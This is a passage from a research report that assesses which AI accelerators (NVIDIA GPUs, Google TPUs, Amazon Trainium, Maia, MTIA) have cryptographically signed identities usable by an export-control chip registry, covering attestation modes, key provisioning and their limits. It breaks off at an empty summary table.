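A valid report in step 3 would show that the GPU model can prove its identity in ordinary use. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the driver might have rejected the request without passing it to the GPU. The tester should then try to bypass the driver by sending SPDM requests directly to the firmware, as Corelib does on Blackwell.

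A registrar might also be able to check a GPU's identity through the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside a server that administrators use to manage it remotely. For the switch trays in its racks, NVIDIA describes a controller that collects signed measurements from the components and sends them to an outside verifier over a dedicated network port. If H100 servers offered something similar for their GPUs, the registrar could do the check without involving the server's operating system. Whether they do would also need testing.

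If every route failed, the tester would know only that H100s don't sign when running the driver and firmware versions used in the test. NVIDIA might still be able to add signing through an update, which a later section covers.

### What turning on CC mode requires

Until someone runs that test, a registrar who wants signatures from Hopper GPUs should plan on using CC mode. The customer using the GPU would notice little. NVIDIA says programs run the same way with CC mode on or off, since the driver and firmware handle the encryption, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also calls the switch seamless for end users. Whoever runs the server has to do most of the work, and the same paper describes substantial modifications across the whole system.

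The server's processor must be able to run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's software cannot read. When NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on the H100, the suitable processors were AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Sapphire Rapids, and Intel had enabled its version only for select customers. An operator with any other processor would have to replace it or move the GPUs to a different server. A plug-in card is easy to move, but a board with eight GPUs is harder.

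The operator then needs the right firmware and system software. When each H100 or H200 has its own virtual machine, NVIDIA's 2025 release notes require GPU firmware from the 96.00.D9 series. The host needs Linux kernel 6.11 or later with an AMD processor, or a modified 6.12 kernel with an Intel processor, and the virtual machine needs Ubuntu 24.04. In the setup instructions from Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, the operator runs a configuration script on an Intel host, reboots the server, and confirms that its start-up firmware has enabled the security feature.

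The work has to run inside the confidential virtual machine. In the basic arrangement, each virtual machine gets one GPU, which is awkward for a model that needs several. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, NVIDIA later introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs. This mode requires driver version 570 or later and version 1.7.0 or later of NVIDIA's firmware package.

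An operator may also have to switch every GPU in the server to CC mode at once. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a tested server with eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, all in CC mode. That configuration doesn't support either of NVIDIA's two methods for sharing a GPU among several users, so a cloud provider couldn't sell fractions of a GPU on that machine.

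CC mode slows some workloads. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so data has to be encrypted and copied through a staging area, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, on its way in or out. A job that constantly moves data between the processor and the GPU should slow down more than one that loads a model once and keeps it in the GPU's memory. Traffic between GPUs can also affect speed, and Protected PCIe leaves the links between them unencrypted to improve performance. Because the slowdown depends on the job, an operator thinking of leaving the mode on permanently would want to measure it on their own workloads.

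A registry could avoid most of that burden because it needs CC mode only while the check runs, but each check would still interrupt the server's work. Suppose, for illustration, that emptying an eight-GPU server of work, switching it to CC mode, checking its GPUs and restoring it takes four hours, and that an hour on one GPU is worth $2. Checking 100,000 GPUs would then take up 400,000 GPU-hours and cost $800,000 in lost work. Annual checks would take about 0.05% of the fleet's time, which seems tolerable for a large operator if its servers already have the right processors, though the first round would probably take longer. Checking Blackwell GPUs through Corelib avoids the interruption and doesn't require CC mode or particular processors.

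### Who can ask for the proof

The person with administrator access to the server, usually the owner or a company that operates the data centre for the owner, is in the best position to check a GPU's identity. On a Blackwell machine they can run the Corelib command at any time, and on a Hopper machine with a suitable processor they can arrange for CC mode.

A cloud customer's options depend on what the provider sells. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains how a customer renting a confidential virtual machine can install NVIDIA's tools and attest the attached GPU. Fleet Intelligence is free for cloud tenants as well as owners, and a tenant who rents a whole Blackwell server with administrator access should be able to use Corelib directly. But a tenant may be unable to change a GPU's mode. In *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, Moon (2025) reported getting the error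 "Operation not permitted" when trying to turn CC mode off from inside a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If providers generally reserve this control, a tenant whose H100 came with the mode off couldn't turn it on to check the chip's identity.

NVIDIA learns about a chip when someone else starts an attestation check. Under its terms for research and development use of its attestation services, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and information that identifies the GPU. It could in principle build a partial record of which chips have attested and from which IP addresses. The addresses would be a poor guide to location because operators can route their traffic through an intermediary, and the Fleet Intelligence agent has a setting for this. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe a way for the company to challenge a GPU whose operator hasn't installed the software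 or asked for attestation.

An outside registry is in an even weaker position because it depends on the operator to pass on its challenge. It can use NVIDIA's online service to check the answer, but it should then get an access key from NVIDIA, because Intel warns that NVIDIA guarantees no level of availability to users without one and may limit their requests. The registry could instead check the signatures itself to avoid relying on the service, but it would still need NVIDIA's revocation data.

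Fleet Intelligence is opt-in, so its coverage is likely to be worst among the chips that matter most for export controls. A company that has smuggled GPUs into a country has a strong reason not to enrol them. If NVIDIA's service were adopted as a registry as it stands, it would therefore mostly list chips whose owners have no reason to hide them.

A legal duty to respond would make the signatures more useful. If a buyer had to declare each Blackwell GPU and answer a challenge every month, for example, a missed answer would give the registrar a reason to investigate. The GPU might be broken, switched off or in transit, and the registrar could ask the owner to produce it. The registrar would still need occasional physical inspections, partly because published physical attacks undermine attestation when the attacker has the hardware.

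## What identity do A100s and gaming GPUs have instead?

NVIDIA's A100s and gaming cards can report a serial number or a similar identifier, but outsiders have no documented way to get a signature from them. The A100 probably contains a unique key, because NVIDIA and Microsoft relied on one in an early trial of confidential computing, but NVIDIA never released a public way to use it. The newest large gaming card, the RTX 5090, shares its chip design with a card that supports attestation, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA gives the gaming version a key.

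The same problem affects the older V100, the A800 (a version of the A100 for China), the L4 and L40S (data-centre cards from the Ada generation), and Jetson modules (small computers for robots and other devices).

### Identifiers that software can read

Anyone logged in to a server with an NVIDIA GPU can normally run nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver. NVIDIA's manual for the tool lists several identifiers that a registrar might use.

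| Identifier | What it identifies | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | One board | Label on the board; software |
| UUID (universally unique identifier) | One GPU | Software only |
| Per Device Identifier (PDI) | One GPU | Software |
| Board part number | A version of a product | InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the board |
| PCI device codes | A model | Software, over the GPU's connection to the server |

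Many cards share the same part number and PCI codes. Every 80 GB A100 plug-in card has vendor code 10DE and device code 20B5, according to an NVIDIA product brief (2022). The serial number belongs to the board, and NVIDIA warns that GPUs on the same board may share one. A registrar who counted serial numbers could therefore undercount the GPUs, so the UUID is a better choice for a database.

NVIDIA's guide to finding serial numbers (2023) gives several ways to read them. An inspector can read the sticker near the card's mounting bracket or scan its bar code. An administrator can run nvidia-smi or, on some servers, query the baseboard management controller, which runs separately from the operating system. Comparing the nvidia-smi and controller readings would catch an operator who had tampered with only one, but the operator controls both.

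None of these methods involves a challenge. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for the software library behind nvidia-smi, describes a function that takes a GPU and returns its serial number as text. The functions for the UUID and PDI work in much the same way. The caller can't supply a random number, and the output isn't signed. Only the separate functions for confidential computing return a certificate or a signed report.

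NVIDIA calls the serial number and the UUID immutable, which presumably means users can't change them on the card. But an operator who had sold an A100 could hide the sale by replacing the library with one that still returned the missing card's serial number, or just by editing the text file before sending it.

### Do GeForce cards have a serial number at all?

Only some cards in GeForce, NVIDIA's gaming range, report a serial number. In *Obtaining Nvidia GPU S/N via linux cli*, jodler303 (2016) posted output from a machine with two GTX 980s, which returned "N/A", and three GTX 1080s, which returned serial numbers. The GTX 1080 results disprove a claim in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, where another user concluded from output posted online that GeForce cards always return "N/A".

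The forum user also noted that several companies make GeForce cards and may not coordinate their numbering. That could explain why some cards report nothing, and it means two cards from different makers might have the same number. In its manual, NVIDIA promises only "very limited information" for most of the GeForce range.

Neither thread covers the RTX 3090, 4090 or 5090, so a registrar would have to test those models. The UUID is probably more dependable, since nvidia-smi uses it when it lists the GPUs in a machine.

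### Why checking a signature doesn't let a chip make one

NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100, but a chip that can check NVIDIA's signature can't necessarily produce one of its own.

The small RSA example from earlier, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7, shows why. Suppose NVIDIA signs a piece of firmware whose hash is 4. It distributes the firmware with the signature 16, and a GPU uses only the public key to check that $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$. Now suppose a registrar asks the GPU to sign the number 5. The correct signature is $5^7 \bmod 33 = 14$, but with keys of a realistic size the GPU could not feasibly calculate it without the private key, which stays at NVIDIA.

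The V100 may work differently, because NVIDIA describes its firmware check as "AES authentication". AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same secret key creates and checks an authentication code. A GPU that uses AES this way has to contain the key, and could in principle use it to answer a challenge. But NVIDIA presumably wants one firmware file to work on many cards, so those cards would need to share the key. A correct answer would then show that the device was a V100, but not which one. The registrar would also need a copy of the key to check the answer, and anyone with a copy could fake an answer.

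By the A100's generation, NVIDIA had also added defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example by briefly changing its voltage, to make it skip a check. Like the firmware checks, these defences don't require a unique key.

### The A100 preview with Microsoft

Ampere Protected Memory did require one. This was the limited form of confidential computing that NVIDIA tried on the A100 before building the full version into the H100. Microsoft announced it for its Azure cloud in *Azure Confidential Computing with NVIDIA GPUs for Trustworthy AI*, and Microsoft Research gives this account of how it worked:

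1. The A100 starts in a confidential mode and sets aside a protected region of its memory. Only authenticated and encrypted traffic can enter or leave the region.
2. The GPU's root of trust (the hardware that holds its first key) measures the firmware.
3. A security microcontroller called SEC2 puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a fresh attestation key. The GPU's unique device key endorses the attestation key.
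4. The driver, running in a protected environment on the server's processor, checks that the report comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU with known firmware.
5. The driver and SEC2 use SPDM messages to agree on an encryption key for the data that passes between them.

The A100s in the preview have much the same key arrangement as the H100, so they could do most of what a certificate registry requires, at least in confidential mode.

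The preview ran on virtual machines with up to four 80 GB A100s. The following year, Microsoft described the preview as the start of its work with NVIDIA on confidential GPUs. Someone answering a question in the NVIDIA forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* called the preview "more of a proof-of-concept" for the H100's version.

### Does an ordinary A100 have a key?

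A standard A100 probably has a signed device identity. Microsoft Research writes that NVIDIA gives the A100's root of trust "a unique identity and a corresponding certificate created during manufacturing". NVIDIA built the preview by writing new firmware for a GPU it was already selling, so it didn't need special silicon. The preview may also explain why NVIDIA's description of its verification results still mentions Ampere.

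In March 2022, NVIDIA added a table to its A100 product brief showing that the GPU's internal root of trust does not provide firmware attestation. In its later article on the H100, NVIDIA listed an on-chip root of trust and measured boot as new features of Hopper, even though the A100 brief also refers to a root of trust "within the GPU chip". NVIDIA seems to use "root of trust" sometimes for hardware that only checks firmware and sometimes for hardware that can also sign.

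These accounts are compatible if the A100 has a key that its standard firmware never uses. NVIDIA may instead have put keys only in a batch of A100s meant for the preview. That seems less likely (perhaps 30%), because Microsoft Research describes the key as a normal part of manufacturing and NVIDIA would have had to plan the batch in advance.

Someone with access to NVIDIA's service for looking up device certificates may be able to check this easily by reading the PDI of an ordinary A100 and requesting its certificate. If NVIDIA returned one, that would be strong evidence that it had given the chip a key. A refusal wouldn't show much, because NVIDIA may have kept the A100 certificates somewhere else or never loaded them into the service. Customers who took part in the preview may also have saved certificates, which would at least show who signed them.

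Even if every A100 has a key, a registrar can't use it without suitable firmware and a published root certificate. The A100 therefore belongs in class 3 (verifiable only by the operator or vendor), though it barely qualifies, because an operator with standard firmware probably can't check the key either. The A800 very likely has the same internals, but the evidence for a key covers only the A100.

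### The extra security chip on some cards

Some A100 cards can attest their firmware using a second chip on the board, the CEC1712, which checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. The CEC1712 also lets NVIDIA revoke keys and lets administrators update firmware without going through the server's operating system.

Attestation normally involves a signature, so the CEC1712 probably has a signing key. NVIDIA's brief doesn't describe a certificate for that key or a way for outsiders to check one. The key would also identify the board rather than the GPU, so the identity might stay the same if someone soldered on a different GPU.

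Many cards don't have the chip. In *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, NVIDIA told customers that it faced a "severe supply shortage" of CEC1712s and would sell the 80 GB A100 card with or without one. It also offered both versions of the A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2, which are smaller or cheaper data-centre cards. NVIDIA expected the GPU's built-in protection to be enough for most customers and recommended the version without the chip to anyone who wanted the fastest delivery.

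A single server may contain both kinds. The server maker's guide, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU*, allows customers to mix them when they add GPUs to a machine. A registrar can tell them apart by the part number on the back of an 80 GB card, which has the form 900-21001-XXXX-0XX with the CEC1712 and 900-21001-XXXX-1XX without it. (The part number is unsigned too, so a remote registrar would have to take the operator's word for it.)

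### Ada cards and Jetson

The forum thread about SPDM is also the most direct evidence on the L4, the L40S and the RTX 4090. When someone asked which NVIDIA GPUs other than the H100 supported SPDM and attestation, the reply was "effectively just Hopper".

The thread was last active on November 29, 2024, more than a year after Ada cards went on sale, so the reply should cover them. It predates the RTX 5090, a Blackwell card that went on sale in 2025, so it can't settle whether that card has a key.

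A forum reply about what customers can use is also weak evidence of what NVIDIA has put in the silicon. The reply acknowledges that the A100 preview had SPDM but excludes the A100 because NVIDIA never turned the preview into a product. An Ada GPU could also contain a key that NVIDIA has never mentioned, though Ada had no preview to suggest one.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not cover Jetson modules either. A company that builds Jetsons into its robots could perhaps set up its own keys for them, but a registrar would then have to trust that company's certificates. The gap matters less for Jetsons than for the other chips, because a Jetson is designed to run a model inside a single device and would be a poor choice for a large training cluster.

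### The RTX 5090 and its certified relative

The RTX 5090 is the hardest case. NVIDIA's papers on its Blackwell gaming cards and its professional cards list the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, respectively, under the same chip design, GB202. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition also uses GB202, and NVIDIA added confidential computing for that edition in August 2025. The release notes don't mention the Workstation Edition or any GeForce card.

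So NVIDIA sells at least three products based on GB202 and documents attestation by name for only one. There are a few possible explanations:

- NVIDIA fuses a key into every GB202 chip, but the RTX 5090's firmware doesn't use it.
- NVIDIA fuses a key into every chip and then permanently disables it on the gaming cards.
- NVIDIA never writes a key to the chips that it sells for gaming.

Whether gaming GPUs have a key depends largely on when NVIDIA writes it. Chipmakers usually test their chips, then sort them and put the best ones in more expensive products. If NVIDIA writes keys before sorting, every GB202 should get one. If it writes them afterwards, it could easily skip the gaming cards, and it may not want to issue and manage certificates for millions of gamers. NVIDIA's public documents don't describe the order.

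NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to reserve confidential computing for its professional cards, but that is weak evidence about whether its other cards have the key, because NVIDIA could withhold the feature through firmware and leave the key in place. Even on the Server Edition, confidential computing requires a particular firmware version (98.02.81.00.01) as well as the right silicon, according to the release notes.

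It would also be a mistake to infer that a Blackwell GPU can't sign because it doesn't support confidential computing, since NVIDIA's Corelib software works outside CC mode. NVIDIA lists "Blackwell" as the generation that Corelib supports without excluding gaming cards, although it may simply not have had them in mind. Someone with an RTX 5090 could try it:

1. Run Corelib on an RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, to confirm that the software and the server are set up correctly.
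2. Run the same command on the RTX 5090 with a new random number.
3. If the RTX 5090 returns a report, check the signature, the random number and the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root.
4. If it doesn't, read the card's PDI and ask NVIDIA's certificate service whether it has a certificate for that number.

A valid report in step 3 would move the RTX 5090 to class 1 (publicly verifiable in ordinary use), and other Blackwell gaming cards might follow. If the card did not produce a report but NVIDIA had a certificate for it, the card would almost certainly have received a key, and a firmware update might make that key usable unless NVIDIA had permanently disabled it. If both attempts failed, NVIDIA more likely never wrote a key, but a software restriction could produce the same result. Until someone runs the test, the RTX 5090 stays in class 5.

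Among older gaming cards, the RTX 4090 uses the same chip design as the L40S, and the RTX 3090 uses the same one as the A40. NVIDIA doesn't document a key inside the GPU for either data-centre card, so the shared designs give little reason to expect one in the gaming cards.

| Chips | Unsigned identifiers | Evidence of a key in the GPU | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Serial number, UUID | None documented | 5 |
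| A100 | Serial number, UUID | Microsoft Research describes one; no public way to use it | 3 |
| A800 | Serial number, UUID | None documented; probably the same as the A100 | 5 |
| L4, L40S | Serial number, UUID | None documented | 5 |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | UUID; serial number uncertain | None documented | 5 |
| RTX 5090 | UUID; serial number uncertain | None documented; shares a chip design with a certified card | 5 |
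| Jetson | Module serial number | None documented | 5 |

These classes apply to the GPU as NVIDIA sells it. If an operator installs a V100 in a server with its own security chip, the server may have a signed identity, which would put that installation in class 4.

### How much these chips still matter

A100s matter less each year for frontier training. According to NVIDIA's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second and the fastest H100 about 989 trillion, so 10,000 A100s have roughly the same peak speed as 3,200 H100s. A leading developer is unlikely to train its next large model on A100s, but they are still useful for running smaller models, adapting existing ones and doing experiments.

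A100s could also appeal to someone who wants to stay out of a certificate registry. Matching 1,000 H100s would take about 3,200 A100s. At 300 watts per card, the GPUs would draw a little under 1 megawatt, which is small for a data centre. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 320,000 A100s and nearly 100 megawatts, and the buyer would have to find most of the cards second-hand. The gap in coverage is therefore a bigger problem for a registry meant to detect small clusters than for one meant to detect the largest training runs.

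The A800 is a harder problem for export controls. Lenovo Press marked Lenovo's A800 products as withdrawn on October 26, 2023, the same month the US tightened its limits on chip exports to China. NVIDIA made the A800 for Chinese customers, so many of those it sold are probably still in China, where a US registrar would most want a signature and would find it hardest to send an inspector.

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre GPUs in large training runs. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the larger A100, and it lacks the fast direct links that let data-centre GPUs work together on one model. It can still run a model that fits on one or a few cards, and a company could fill a room with them to do so. It is unclear how many companies do this, because shops sell the same card to gamers. A registry of every RTX 4090 would mostly list gamers' cards, so it would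 probably have to set a threshold, such as the number of cards at one site, and enforce it with something other than a signature.

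## Do Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and other cloud-built chips have signed identities?

Google's recent TPUs run in machines that have signed identities, but only Google, or an auditor it lets in, can check those identities. Amazon lets anyone check a signature from a server with its AI chips, presumably including Trainium, but the signature belongs to a rented virtual machine and doesn't identify the chips. There appears to be no public description of a signed identity for Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA.

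Cloud companies build accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so they have less need than NVIDIA for an identity that outsiders can check. Someone who rents an NVIDIA GPU but distrusts the server's owner can turn to NVIDIA for proof of the chip's identity. When Google rents out a TPU, it is both the maker and the owner, so a certificate from Google gives little assurance to a customer who distrusts Google. The value of each chip's identity therefore depends on whether the key is on the accelerator or in the server around it, who certifies the key, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

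### How Google makes a Titan key

The best-documented key in Google's data centres is in Titan, a small security chip that Google first designed in 2014 and puts in servers, network equipment and other hardware. Titan sits between a processor and the memory that holds its start-up firmware, and blocks access to that memory until it has checked the firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, the processor can be a server's CPU, its management controller or a machine-learning accelerator.

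Each Titan chip gets its identity in a locked, automated room at the plant that packages and tests it:

1. A machine connects the new chip to another Titan chip, which Google calls a Scribe.
2. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never learns the secret.
3. The new chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a record.
4. The Scribe signs the record, and Google stores it in a database.
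5. When a machine containing the chip later joins Google's network, Google's systems look for the chip's public key in the database.

Google therefore runs something close to a certificate registry, although it lists Titan chips and not TPUs. In theory, the process is also a little safer than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's promise to destroy all copies of each H100's private key implies that copies exist for a while, whereas a Titan chip creates its secret internally. A stolen Scribe would also be of little use, because it loses its signing key when powered off.

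Outsiders have to rely on Google's own account of all this, and Google doesn't offer them a way to search the database. Even if it did, the original Titan chips would be awkward to check because they use Google's own certification scheme, since they predate the relevant industry standards.

### How Titan reached TPUs

In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on data from people's phones and is designed to stop even Google's staff from reading the data. The models run on TPUs, so Google had to secure those as well as ordinary servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Titanium, the security architecture that includes Titan, "expanded to TPU hardware" with Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU.

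A TPU server must pass attestation before it can handle private data. Titan anchors measurements that run from the first changeable code up to the operating system. An internal Google service compares these measurements with reference values that Google also keeps internally, and confirms the machine's identity using factory-installed keys bound to Titan. If everything matches, the server receives the credentials it needs to communicate with the rest of the system.

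Google calls this attestation "internal-facing". A user's phone connects to a front-end server with an AMD processor, which passes the request to a TPU server. The phone never receives a signature from the TPU server, so the user relies on Google having checked each machine along the way.

The measurements include an operating system, which runs on the server's CPU, so they describe the server at least as much as the TPUs. Google doesn't specify whether the Titan chip is on the server's main board or on a board with the TPUs. Either way, it is a separate chip, so the identity could stay the same if someone replaced the accelerator. The CEC1712 on some A100 cards has the same weakness.

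The number of TPUs would also be uncertain. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, comes in pods of up to 9,216 chips. Suppose each server in a full pod has four TPUs and one Titan chip. A registrar who somehow obtained a signature from every server would have 2,304 signatures, but would have to rely on the servers' software to report that each had four TPUs attached.

### Is there a key inside the TPU itself?

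A TPU may also contain Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into the processor. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture*, last updated in September 2024, lists Caliptra and Titan as separate components. Titan protects a machine or a card, while Caliptra protects a single chip package, gives it a unique ID and signs measurements with a key unique to the hardware. If a TPU contains Caliptra and Google has certified its key, the TPU has a full signed device identity.

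Google has a good reason to want a root of trust inside the processor. It treats the wiring on a circuit board as untrustworthy, and Google Cloud points out that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the fairly slow connection between it and the processor. An internal root of trust removes that connection.

But Google doesn't identify any TPU generation that contains Caliptra. It says only that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". That could mean some TPUs already had Caliptra in 2024, or just that Caliptra suits chips of that kind. The paper on Private AI Compute, published a year later, mentions only Titan when describing attestation on TPU servers. This is weak evidence that Trillium doesn't have Caliptra, or that Google wasn't using it for attestation.

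Ironwood is a better candidate for a signed identity. TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025) lists an on-chip root of trust among its features. It doesn't mention Caliptra, and "root of trust" can mean hardware that only checks firmware, as it does when NVIDIA uses the term for the A100. But Google has said it wants to put the security boundary at the chip package, so each Ironwood chip seems likely (perhaps 70%) to have its own key.

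For TPU v5 and earlier, the evidence covers only the server, not the TPU itself. Google says Titanium first came to TPUs with Trillium, which suggests that earlier TPUs lacked it, or at least lacked the version that Private AI Compute needed. Their servers could still have had Titan chips, since Titan is much older than Trillium and Google uses it to check its production machines generally.

On a strict reading, every TPU now in service belongs in class 4 (host identity only). Trillium and Ironwood would move to class 3 (verifiable only by the operator or vendor) if Google confirmed that the chips themselves have keys. A registrar can't use the identity in either case, but the difference would matter if Google opened its system to outsiders. They could count individual TPUs if each had its own key, but only machines or boards if the key were in Titan.

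Caliptra's open design might help too, since researchers could read it, whereas they had to reconstruct the H100's. They would still need Google's root certificate, and they couldn't easily confirm that a finished TPU matched the published design.

### What NCC Group's review adds

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 person-days of work by the firm's ten consultants. The review of the overall architecture, which included the TPU platform, took 21 of those person-days. The more detailed work that followed concentrated on software, such as the encryption library and the front-end server, so the review gives little independent evidence about keys in the TPUs.

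A central system called Borg Prime, which manages the jobs running on Google's network, examines each server's hardware evidence and issues a signed, time-limited token. Other servers accept this token instead of examining the evidence themselves. Anderson and colleagues describe Borg Prime as the central gatekeeper and note that Google, acting as a whole organisation, could make it issue fraudulent tokens.

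They judged that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. They also argued that users have to trust whoever makes the hardware, because the chip has to see the data it processes. That standard is fair for a privacy service, but a registrar needs to check the company that controls Borg Prime.

The reviewers also found that an outside auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to trace the system's software back to its source. They concluded that only Google and the auditors it admits can verify whether parts of the system have been compromised. Their conclusion is about software, but Google hasn't documented an easier way for outsiders to check the hardware.

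Google publishes a ledger with a hash of each program that Private AI Compute uses, but there is no equivalent ledger for TPUs or Titan chips. Google also plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence to confirm that the servers run only approved programs. If the evidence included each Titan chip's public key, the experts could perhaps count the keys too, but that isn't the stated purpose.

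### Will TPU 8tx be different?

In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its eighth-generation TPU for customers with especially sensitive data. AMD, which supplies the host server's CPU, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the 8tx and the three other eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so the 8tx is not yet part of the installed base.

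The main known difference between Google's 8tx and its 8t, a chip for large training runs, is the host processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the two use the same silicon, but the 8tx's host has an AMD EPYC processor instead of the Arm-based Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google switched because the confidential-computing software it has had audited runs only on x86 processors such as EPYC.

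An AMD processor can sign an attestation report that third parties can verify, so a customer should be able to check the host of an 8tx. Whether the customer could also check the TPU depends on Google. If Google gave customers a certificate for each TPU, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs, the 8tx would be in class 2 (publicly verifiable only in CC mode) or better. If Google checked the TPUs itself and asked customers to rely on the result, the 8tx would stay in class 3 or 4.

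If 8tx chips turn out to have certified keys, the 8t very likely has the hardware for them too, because it uses the same silicon. But as with NVIDIA's RTX 5090, shared silicon wouldn't prove that Google had written and certified a key for each 8t chip. The technical documentation that Google releases with the 8tx will be worth checking for signs of certified keys, especially a root certificate or a command that takes a nonce.

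### What Amazon's servers sign

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published much more than Google about how outsiders can verify its signatures. In September 2025, AWS announced "EC2 instance attestation" and said that it covers instances with AI chips and GPUs (AWS, 2025). EC2 is Amazon's service for renting computers, and an instance is one rented machine, usually a virtual one. The announcement doesn't name Trainium, but Trainium is presumably included because it is Amazon's main AI chip.

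The customer first builds a disk image containing all the software the instance will run and records reference hashes for it. The customer then starts an instance from that image and requests an attestation document. NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that Amazon provides to the instance, generates the document, and the Nitro Hypervisor, the software that runs Amazon's virtual machines, signs it. Anyone who has the reference hashes can compare them with those in the document. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* says this can prove "to any party" that an instance runs only trusted software.

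An outsider can do most of the checking without Amazon's help. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives a download address for the 30-year root certificate and a fingerprint to confirm that the download is genuine. The verifier can also supply a nonce. However, AWS leaves a gap by telling verifiers to turn off the usual check of revocation lists. It doesn't say why, but the reason may be that the certificates below the root are short-lived.

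So Amazon meets much of the standard for a publicly verifiable identity, but the identity is the instance's. The signed document has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Module ID | ID of the Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document |
| Timestamp | Time at which the document was created |
| Digest | Type of hash used |
| Measurements | Hashes of the instance's boot code, settings and software |
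| Certificate and issuing certificates | Chain up to Amazon's root |
| Public key, user data, nonce | Optional values supplied by the customer or verifier |

None of these fields is for an accelerator, and the measurements don't identify one either. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* shows that they cover items such as the boot manager, the secure-boot policy and the command line that starts the operating system. Amazon keeps the values for its own early boot code constant so that it can update the code without breaking customers' checks. The attestation document therefore wouldn't reveal a change to that code.

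The document is also a poor way to count machines. A customer can delete an instance and start another an hour later, perhaps on the same server. AWS says only that the module ID belongs to the hypervisor module that issued the document, so the ID may not stay with one physical server. A registrar who collected documents for a year could easily count the same 16 chips many times.

### Could a registrar use Amazon's signature anyway?

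The optional user-data field offers a partial way around this. Suppose a company rents an instance with 16 Trainium2 chips and a registrar wants to confirm it. They could proceed as follows:

1. The registrar approves a disk image with a small program that lists the accelerators attached to the instance. The image allows nobody to log in, a setup that AWS supports.
2. The company starts the instance from that image, and the registrar sends a nonce.
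3. The program reads the identifiers of the 16 chips and puts them in the user-data field. The field holds 1,024 bytes, so 16 identifiers of 32 bytes each would take up half of it.
4. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document.
5. The registrar checks the signature, the nonce and the hashes. The hashes show that the approved program produced the list.

This assumes that software inside the instance can read a stable identifier from each chip. If it can, the list would be very hard for the customer to fake, because changing the program would change the hashes. The list would therefore be more trustworthy than a serial number that the customer has copied into a spreadsheet.

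The signature doesn't help against Amazon, which holds the root key and also runs the hypervisor, so it controls what hardware the program sees. If the registrar is checking Amazon's own count of its chips, it is still relying on Amazon's statement.

### Does a Trainium chip have its own key?

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a conference talk by an Amazon vice president (Wilson, 2026), identifies the Nitro Security Chip, which is separate from the accelerator, as the hardware root of trust. One slide shows Nitro attestation "extending" trust to AI workloads, and another describes the system as keeping data confidential across AI accelerators by design. Neither slide mentions a key or certificate for an individual accelerator.

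An overview talk could easily leave out such a detail, so the omission is only weak evidence that Trainium2 and Trainium3 have no keys. For example, Amazon might use keys internally to confirm that a replacement chip is genuine, without telling customers.

Amazon also has less reason to publish such a key. It protects customers from its own staff mainly by giving staff no way to log in to the servers or read an instance's memory. Wilson supports this with a 2023 outside review and a 330,000-line computer-checked proof about a newer component that isolates virtual machines. A customer who accepts that argument already trusts Amazon's servers and doesn't need separate proof from the Trainium chip.

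Trainium2 and Trainium3 therefore belong in class 4, as do TPUs. However, outsiders can verify Amazon's host identity but not Google's. A registrar could start collecting Amazon's signatures from willing customers now, but for TPUs it would have to negotiate with Google first.

### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft and Meta use these chips in their own data centres, and neither company appears to have documented a key in them, an authority that certifies one, or a way for outsiders to send a challenge. Microsoft co-founded the Caliptra project with Google, AMD and NVIDIA, so a recent Maia chip could plausibly contain Caliptra. But Microsoft's support for the project doesn't show that any particular chip does, and a chip with Caliptra would still need someone to certify its key.

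Maia and MTIA are in class 5 (no documented signed identity) for now. Their servers may well have signed identities, and documentation of those would move the chips to class 4. If the chips themselves have keys, each company most likely certifies its own hardware and checks it internally, as Google does.

| Chip | Where the documented key is | Who certifies it | Can outsiders check it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
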